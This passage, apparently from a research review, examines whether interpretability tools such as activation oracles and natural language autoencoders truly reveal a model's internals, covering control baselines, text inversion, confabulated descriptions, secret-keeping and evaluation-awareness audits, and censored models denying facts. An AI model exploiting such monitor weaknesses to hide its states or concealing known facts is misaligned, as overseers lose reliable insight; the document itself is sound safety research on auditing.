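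The smaller model's expected error is only slightly lower, at 1.037 against 1.040 for the true model. With 59 cases instead of 50, the true model would have the lower error. But even with unlimited data, dropping x₂ raises the prediction error by just 0.017, less than 2% of the noise, while the coefficient stays wrong by 0.27. A large mistake about causes can therefore make almost no difference to a predictive score.

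With only 50 cases, the true model also estimates β₁ badly, because the data contain little information for separating the effects of two factors that move together. The estimate's standard error is about 0.32, which is larger than the smaller model's bias. Wu and colleagues note that simplified models sometimes estimate the coefficients better too, as measured by average squared error, and the smaller model does so here. However, a standard 95% confidence interval around its coefficient would contain the true value only about half the time, so the analyst would be far too confident.

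In *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, Hjort (2026) asks how far this trade-off extends beyond linear regression. Adding a parameter to a model reduces bias but increases sampling variability, and Hjort derives a general limit on how wrong the narrower model can be before the wider one gives better estimates.

### Breiman's two cultures

Nine years before Shmueli's paper, Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, accused statisticians of caring too little about prediction. He described two cultures in the field. Data modellers assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation, and draw conclusions from the coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and test it on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

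Breiman thought the data-modelling culture had produced many false conclusions. In one study of university salaries, a linear regression gave a statistically significant coefficient for gender, which people accepted as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that the statisticians had focused on the model instead of the problem, and that researchers of the time seldom checked whether a linear model could have produced their data. Judea Pearl, who developed the causal ladder, returned to Breiman's paper in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020). Pearl had originally read it as an attempt to distinguish models that describe data from causal models of how the data arose. But a regression coefficient isn't automatically causal, so a model can belong to the data-modelling culture without explaining how the data arose.

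Models with about the same accuracy can give different accounts of the same data, which counts against inferring explanations from accurate models. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same incident differently. An analyst who wants the best equation using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appeared in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new cases, each giving a different picture of the data.

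Yet Breiman also argued that higher predictive accuracy is associated with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. His main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables to predict survival. Guessing that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model, reduced this only to 17.4%, and its coefficients indicated that variables 7 and 11 were important. When Breiman used those two alone, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than guessing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an error of 12.3% and identified variables 12 and 17 as important. Using either of these alone gave an error of 14.3%.

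Breiman was clearly right about the logistic regression, whose poor accuracy was a warning that its list of important variables was worthless. But his two arguments are in tension, because accuracy can eliminate bad models and still leave many good ones that disagree. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and using both predicted no better than using one. Breiman measured a variable's importance by scrambling its values and counting how many more mistakes the forest made. This showed how much the forest relied on the variable. But nobody had changed anything in a patient, so the forest could not show which of the two variables affected survival, or whether either did.

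The statisticians Bradley Efron and D. R. Cox raised related doubts in replies published with the paper. Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was "important", and observed that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Cox accepted that a purely empirical method may be best when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting. But people often want predictions about quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

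### Prediction as a test of explanations

Shmueli thinks that prediction matters even to scientists who want explanations, and that many fields do too little of it. She sees predictive tests as a "reality check" on theories. A prediction either comes true or it doesn't, whereas an explanatory model can never be confirmed and is hard to contradict. In finance, for example, academics relied for years on a few standard models, which they judged by their fit to past data. Shmueli reports that these models did very poorly in practice.

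Prediction can also show how much is left to explain. If a flexible algorithm predicts an outcome far better than the best theory, the theory is missing something in the data. If even the best algorithm predicts badly, researchers may need new measurements before a new theory.

Shmueli therefore treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, and wants researchers to report both. A model can score high on one and low on the other. Sailors navigated successfully by Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, long after astronomers had shown it was wrong. Darwin's theory of evolution was a great explanatory advance, although scientists could not easily test it by predicting new outcomes.

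The psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argue more forcefully for prediction in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017). They argue that their field's focus on causes has produced intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict what people will do. They recommend borrowing methods from machine learning, including routine testing on new data, and expect that more attention to prediction will eventually lead to better understanding. Their position is close to that of Huang and colleagues, though Yarkoni and Westfall present prediction as a route to understanding, not as proof of it.

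In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two aims. They sort research by whether it estimates the effects of particular factors or predicts outcomes, and by whether conditions resemble those already observed or have changed, perhaps through an intervention. Ordinary predictive modelling predicts outcomes under familiar conditions. They want more "integrative modelling", which uses causal knowledge to predict outcomes when conditions change.

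The two-factor example shows why this is a harder test. With plenty of data, the smaller model's extra error is 0.017 while the factors' correlation stays at 0.9. If the correlation disappeared in new cases, the extra error would be 0.163, more than nine times as large. By testing under new conditions, researchers can therefore detect a mistake about causes that they would barely notice under familiar ones, if they choose a change that separates the factors.

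### Which differences apply to a concept decoder

A decoder trained only to minimise prediction error is a predictive model in Shmueli's sense, but unlike most such models, it can produce output that sounds like an explanation. A random forest gives a doctor a probability, whereas a decoder may give a safety team a sentence about legal liability that looks like a reason even if training rewarded only accuracy.

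Any association that improves a decoder's predictions lowers its loss, whether or not the association is causal. A barometer reading, for example, helps predict a storm without causing it. Similarly, a decoder could use harmfulness to predict refusal even if harmfulness does not cause the refusal.

The difference between theory and data also applies here. Training finds whatever function of the activations predicts refusal, without anyone first proposing a cause. Huang and colleagues' bottleneck limits how many concepts the decoder can use at once, but not what role those concepts play in the subject model. The English label on a concept is like one of Shmueli's constructs, and the direction in the activations is its measurable stand-in. The prediction loss does not measure whether the label and the direction match, which may be why the dictionary that did worse at answering questions had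 the more relevant descriptions.

Whether the decoder predicts or explains depends on how people use it. A warning system would use it to predict what a model will do, while an investigator who asks why a model refused would use it to explain a known outcome. Several descriptions of the activations may fit that outcome equally well, and a good forecasting record does not measure how well the decoder chooses among them.

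The bias-variance argument applies only partly to decoders. Shmueli's smaller model predicted better because the sample was small, whereas decoders train on far more data. A shortage of data is therefore probably not the main reason a decoder would arrive at a wrong explanation, although decoders also have far more parameters than a two-factor equation. However much data there is, leaving out a cause can still add very little prediction error. If the correlation in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, relying on x₁ alone would add less than 0.002 to the prediction error, even if only x₂ had an effect. A decoder with room for only 16 concepts per token has to leave many out, and when two concepts nearly always occur together, keeping the wrong one would barely change its loss.

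## Whether a decoder's accuracy comes from the model's internals

A decoder can answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the subject model. Suppose it receives the activations from the prompt "The capital of France is" and answers "Paris". It may have detected what the subject model was about to write. But activations also contain a lot of information about the prompt, and the decoder is itself a language model, so it could have recovered the prompt and completed the sentence on its own.

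*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information *privileged* if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by outside means such as prompting. The input text is not privileged, because anyone who runs the model already has it.

### Answering from the text

Li and colleagues began with six tests that earlier researchers had used as evidence that decoders work. In each test, the subject model processes a text that mentions a person or thing, and the decoder must supply a related fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation that contains a star. They tested Pan and colleagues' LatentQA decoder and an older method, Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model with no extra training and has that copy describe it. As a baseline, they gave an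 ordinary copy of the model the original text and question, with no activations.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the LatentQA decoder and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B-Instruct, a similar model, the decoder scored 61% and the baseline 68%. Because the baseline matched or beat the decoder, a good score on these tests is no evidence that the decoder used the subject model's processing, though it may have done so.

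The team then checked whether a decoder could recover the input text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15. They then passed its reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. This two-step system averaged 64%, against 61% for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. The two-step system did at least as well on four of the six tests and worse on the two about athletes.

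In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this route *text inversion*. They consider Activation Oracles especially prone to it because in about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle's task is to name words near the activations it receives.

To control for it, they wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one that lacked information the model needed, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, like "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. The oracle received activations from the same words in both versions, although the model was in a different situation. It gave both versions the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases.

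The oracles' tendency to answer "No" to nearly every question cannot explain this result, because when nothing was missing, 59% of the oracle's answers still indicated missing information. Its answers varied between phrases but almost never changed with the model's state. However, no decoder could have passed this test if the activations over such short phrases do not represent the missing information.

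In a second experiment, Jakkli and colleagues studied moments when a model abandons a line of reasoning. They took cases in which the oracle had correctly named the reason, and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would turn back for a different reason. They kept the words whose activations the oracle received, such as "Wait,", the same. In one case, the model had been checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and after the edit it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" came just before the words whose activations it received. In 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those words. The oracle must have used the activations, since it never received the earlier text, but it may have recovered only the wording of that text from them.

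In a larger set of about 2,300 such moments, roughly 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, so some of the oracle's accuracy may come from the model's internals.

### Answering from the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder needs knowledge of the world as well as the text to get from "United States" to "dollar". That knowledge could come from the subject model or from the decoder itself, which is usually a copy of the subject model. Li and colleagues separated these two sources by teaching models about fictional people.

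Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person six attributes, including a country of origin and a favourite food. In the original version, the attributes fit the background that the person's name suggests. A second version shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third uses made-up names and attributes. The researchers trained Llama on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked the LatentQA decoder about them. In a separate test, they taught the facts to the decoder instead of Llama. The accuracies below are averages over the six attributes.

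| What the subject model had learned | What the decoder had learned | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | Nothing about these people | 33% |
| The same facts, shuffled | Nothing about these people | 4% |
| Made-up names and facts | Nothing about these people | 0% |
| Made-up names and facts | The same names and facts | 24% |
| Nothing about these people | Made-up names and facts | 27% |

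The score of 33% is weak evidence that the decoder read the model's activations, because stereotypes about names could have helped it guess. In the shuffled version, where those stereotypes no longer help, the decoder received activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, but its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones.

The last row is even more damaging. The subject model had never encountered these people, so a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report, yet the decoder scored slightly higher than when the subject model had the facts. Guessing may account for some of both scores, because that decoder's training data had ten or fewer possible answers for each attribute.

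The zero in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decoder could score only by producing made-up words it had never encountered. The facts may also have been hard for any tool to extract, since even a probe trained directly on the activations averaged only about 25% in the larger version of this test. Li and colleagues also note that they used small models and mostly question-answering tasks.

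If the decoder is taught whatever the subject model has learned in order to fix the mismatch, a correct answer could come from either the decoder or the subject model. Training a decoder on activations from the model under audit is also risky, because that kind of training caused the blind spots that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes.

Shared knowledge also affected an audit that was closer to real safety work. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can state facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but they often deny these facts or refuse to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether such a model was hiding information about, for example, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The oracle was a further-trained copy of Qwen3 and had the same facts. It sometimes revealed more without the model's activations than with them, apparently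 because its training had weakened the censorship. An auditor could therefore have received a true and alarming answer from an oracle that had no access to the model's activations.

### Tests that meaningless structure can pass

Some tests are flawed because a decoder would score well even if the model contained nothing relevant to find. Researchers faced this problem with probes well before concept decoders existed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech had found grammar in a language model's activations or had just learned the labelling task.

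Their *control task* replaces the real labels with random ones. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned this scheme from ordinary text. A probe can master it only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*:

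selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe built from a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. In another task, identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically, one neural-network probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Memorisation can raise accuracy even on new sentences, since most of their words also appear in the training sentences.

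A concept decoder is a full language model, so it can memorise far more than either probe, but its results on control tasks are harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe, and this probe scored 74% on random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

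The method is still useful when researchers design the random labels to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their counterparts trained on shuffled labels.

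Another approach is to run the same test on a network whose learned weights have been replaced with random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies randomised in this way. They had a language model label the autoencoders' dictionary entries. To score a label, they showed a model the label and some passages with marked words, and asked whether those words were the ones that activated the entry.

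For the larger models, scores from trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained network but replaced its input with fresh noise at each word, so a repeated word no longer produced the same numbers. Labels can apparently score well even if the network has learned nothing, as long as the input is consistent. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve patterns already in the text, such as the recurrence of particular words. An entry that responds to one word is easy to label correctly, whether or not the network uses it.

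The dictionaries did differ in a way the scores did not reflect. Entries from random networks responded to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. So Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. But Huang and colleagues' auto-interp score is the same kind of measure, so it also needs a random-network baseline.

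In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations but found only 7 to 9% of the directions.

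*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these comparisons into a general rule. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the photographs' emotional content. The analysis had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

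For the salmon, a standard statistical correction removes the error. With neural networks it often isn't enough, because a random network really does carry information about its input, and a probe can find much more of it than chance would predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the entire analysis again on B randomised versions of the network. If k of them score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

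p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random versions match the real score, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

The paper applies the test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the words themselves, but the network's learned processing has not measurably added to it.

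Some findings hold up when the trained model is compared with one whose layers are random. In a small Pythia model, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places moderately well from the embeddings of their names, before any layer had processed them. Random layers made the predictions worse, but predictions from the trained model's later layers stayed clearly more accurate than that baseline. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what the names supplied.

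### What text reconstruction cannot explain

Some decoders give correct answers that are neither in the text nor in their own weights. The clearest example is in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. All three processed the same text, and a single decoder, trained only on the original model, described their activations and gave three different answers. A decoder that relied on the text would have given the same answer for all three, which could be right for at most one of them.

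Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on invented people by rerunning PersonaQA with shuffled facts that the oracle had never learned. The oracle was 14% accurate on the open-weight models, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle, and neither the text nor a stereotype could have supplied the answers. The comparison is slightly imprecise, however, because training may also have made the oracle better at guessing plausible foods and sports. Giving the trained oracle activations from a model that had never learned the facts would measure how much of the 14% came from guessing.

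Huang and colleagues' test with injected concepts provides similar evidence. So does a test by Jakkli and colleagues, whose other results were mostly negative. They added a weak "pirate" direction to a model, which barely changed its writing. A language model reading that writing did not detect the shift, but the oracle did.

These successes may come from easier cases than the ones that matter for safety. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, even on the first few words of unrelated text. A secret that researchers have just trained into a model may therefore be unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this in two of their three secret-keeping tests by choosing models whose training data was 90% general conversation. An injected direction may likewise be easier to read than a concept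 that arises naturally.

Information read from the internals is also not necessarily privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. For example, the open-weight models in the PersonaQA test could answer most of the questions when asked directly. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than the best method that used no internals, which had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

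### The comparison a decoder has to win

To count as evidence about a model's internals, a decoder's accuracy must at least exceed both chance and the accuracy of a language model that receives the full text and the same question but no activations. That language model should also have the same training in answering such questions, since otherwise the decoder might score higher because it was better trained. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference version of work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends a run without activations as a standard check. In a comparison of this kind, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B did worse than a more capable model that read only the transcript. Huang and colleagues' decoder did better than Llama itself at naming the dangerous topic in the *Dream* jailbreak, but Llama had no special training for the task and was the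 model the jailbreak was designed to fool.

A decoder that loses to a text reader may still be using the internals, just not very well. A more direct test keeps the text, the question and the decoder the same and changes only the subject model's internal state, in a way that changes the correct answer. For each question, researchers can compare

accuracy with the right activations − accuracy with activations from another state on the same text

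Both terms are scored against the same correct answer. If the decoder relies only on the text and its own knowledge, its answers will be the same on average in both conditions, so the difference between the two terms will be about zero. The three models with different hidden words provide this comparison, and the decoder succeeds. Li and colleagues similarly recommend tests on which the subject model and the decoder would give different answers to the same input.

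The comparison has to use the kind of question the safety claim depends on, because a decoder that succeeds on one kind may fail on another. For example, the oracles that detected a faint pirate persona could not detect whether a model was working on a problem with missing information.

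## Whether a useful description of an activation is a true one

A decoder can draw on the subject model's activations and still describe them wrongly. This problem is especially clear in natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Their main training stage measures only how much of the activation a second model can rebuild from the description, and never compares the description with a correct answer.

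### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each autoencoder from two copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one word, and writes four or five short snippets describing the activation. The *reconstructor* is cut off at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and estimates the original activation from the description alone.

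If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to reduce

Loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the estimate. The researchers scale every activation to the same length first, so only its direction matters. They report results as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − Loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

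Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the team began with a *warm start*. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each passage a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage that stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the next text had to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty". The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Claude wrote the summaries from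 the text alone, so they are guesses about the subject model.

The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer each one's reconstruction is to the original activation, so better descriptions become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. The loss doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text even as their FVE rose. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

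Huang and colleagues' decoder is scored by prediction. It has to give an answer that can be checked, so a wrong answer raises its loss. An autoencoder's description isn't checked for truth, because it is scored by how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. A false sentence therefore doesn't raise the loss if the reconstructor can still recover the activation, and a true sentence lowers it only by helping with that recovery.

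Researchers can produce these descriptions without labelled answers or a question. When Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian although nobody had asked about the language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention like this is better evidence than an answer to a leading question, because a decoder can guess that answer from the question.

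### Claims that readers can check against the text

To measure how often the descriptions are wrong, the team ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the text. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 64% correct for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text.

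Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team looks for recurring themes and gives little weight to a detail that appears once. But recurrence doesn't independently confirm a claim, because the same verbalizer could make the same mistake about several similar activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to detect false claims, which should not help it rebuild the activation. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect a reward that favoured true claims to reduce it.

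All of these checks concern claims about the input text, such as whether a passage mentions a king, which anyone can verify by reading it. A transcript doesn't show what the model was planning, so the error rate for claims about its processing could be higher or lower.

### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness, accuracy and writing separately, using a language model as a separate judge for each. The usefulness judge received a description and a question, but not the text. The accuracy judge received the description and the text, and marked each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. The writing judge received only the description and counted unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages.

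One test measured usefulness by having a judge pick the true next 32 tokens of a document from ten candidates. With descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models, the judge was right 96.6 to 99.0% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the text failed to support, or contradicted, 76 to 93% of the claims in those autoencoders' descriptions.

One of the examples shows how a description can be useful but partly false. A text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the sentence was giving someone's real name, but the names it included were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It would still be enough to recognise the right continuation among unrelated ones. Two of the invented surnames end like the real one, so the activation may have contained some information about its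 spelling.

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders on three open models with Anthropic's recipe. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Because both rose during training, the correlations don't show that one caused the other, but better reconstruction clearly did not prevent confabulation. Anthropic, which found a flat rate, used larger models and a different judge, which may explain the disagreement.

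The descriptions did become more informative over the same period. The researchers paired similar texts that gave opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probability the judge gave the correct answer when it saw the text's own description rather than the other text's. This gap roughly doubled early in training, though mostly because the other text's description became more misleading.

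A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the activation. If a model wrongly represents an English-speaking user as probably Russian, a description mentioning Russian is unsupported by the conversation but correct about the model. A claim that the text supports can also be false of the activation, since one activation does not retain every fact in the text before it. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation and future text from their count, partly because the source text cannot show whether they are true. Their figures therefore measure how far readers can trust descriptions of the text, and are only indirect evidence about descriptions of the model.

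They also identified a flaw in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that says only "horizontal" is informative, because it rules out two of the four. But right and left cancel out, so the average of the remaining directions is still zero, and the reconstructor has no better single guess than before. With everything scaled to length one, the lowest achievable loss is

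2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Information that leaves μ unchanged earns no reward.

The alternative, *Flow-NLA*, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the description. If the noisy version is about equally close to "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor tell them apart, so the verbalizer receives a reward for using it.

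| Subject model | Training method | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's released version | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same recipe, retrained | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's released version | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Same recipe, retrained | 96.2% | 77.8% |
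| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Same recipe, retrained | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% |

The tools in the table choose the continuation with nearly the same accuracy, but their shares of bad claims differ by more than 30 percentage points. A team that compared them only on prediction would have almost no reason to prefer the one whose claims are more accurate. Even with Flow-NLA, most claims lack support, and its reward still does not check whether they are true.

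### Nearly the same score from false statements

Zhang and Turner tested whether reconstruction needs true statements. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only the summaries used for the warm start. One set of summaries was normal. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false, and nearly all of them were.

After the warm start, the autoencoder trained on false statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal one. Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70, but it didn't make the descriptions accurate. At the end of training, a judge rated only 0.7% of claims from the autoencoder first trained on false statements as plausible given the text. For the normal autoencoder, this share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Zhang and Turner write "plausible" instead of "true" because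 nobody knows what the model was computing.

Training did remove some bad content. In another run, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. Because it never varied, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up part of a 150-token limit. The reward therefore removes content that doesn't help reconstruction, but a false statement that varies with the activation can remain.

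Zhang and Turner offer two possible reasons why false descriptions work so well. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word may carry much of the useful information. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and its normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The result is still an example of Breiman's Rashomon effect, because the two sets of descriptions score almost equally but differ about tenfold in plausibility.

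### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness comes from the test itself and not just from today's tools. They define an explanation as faithful if it correctly describes the role an internal state plays in producing the output. But a description only has to identify an activation for the activation to be reconstructed from it.

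Someone might describe an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

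Their other example comes from an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas as an intermediate step and answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The original activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both descriptions refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to the answer. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas from each would score them equally.

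Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealisation. A real activation contains much more than Texas, and the two phrases would probably give different reconstructions. But the difference would depend on which reconstruction was closer to the activation, and the closer one need not come from the phrase that explains more. Both phrases are also true of Texas, so this example shows that the score can fail to detect an explanation, while in the "sorry" example it would fail to detect a false one.

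Anthropic's deletion experiment seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, because true claims contributed more to reconstruction than false ones. They reply that false claims close to the topic also contributed more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. That is reasonable, but a false claim close to the topic can also be partly true, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate closeness from truth. Their other reply, which is harder to answer, is that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment never tested a claim about what an activation does.

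The evidence on evaluation awareness does concern the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made tests more realistic, and they also pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. When they pushed the activations, mentions of testing in the descriptions rose or fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they deny that this makes it a belief about being tested, since a state representing artificial-looking prompts could behave the same way.

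That alternative fits the direction experiment less well, because the team built the direction from a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not say this. But adding that direction might only put the topic of testing into the activations. Two of the 50 real coding transcripts that the team examined were classified as "aware". Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the autoencoder seems to have detected their topic.

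Other evidence is more favourable to the autoencoders. In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, descriptions suggested that the model had ignored a calculator's wrong result in favour of an answer it had already worked out, and a separate causal method supported this. Editing a description and using the change to steer the model can also alter its output. Šekrst and Geld leave open that some descriptions of a state's role are true, but they argue that something other than the reconstruction score has to confirm them, and for hidden aims in a real model there may be no independent record to check.

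The same reasoning applies to decoders scored by prediction whenever training grades only the predicted outcome and not the reason given for it. Zhang and Turner's result suggests that Šekrst and Geld may concede too much when they say that descriptions usually identify the active state accurately. A false description of the text can also identify an activation if the reconstructor has learned what it stands for.

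### Measuring how little one false claim costs

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between *identification*, matching a description to the right activation, and *discrimination*, telling a true description of an activation from a false one. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a released autoencoder and 40 real conversations. Each description was scored by how similar the activation reconstructed from it was to the real one.

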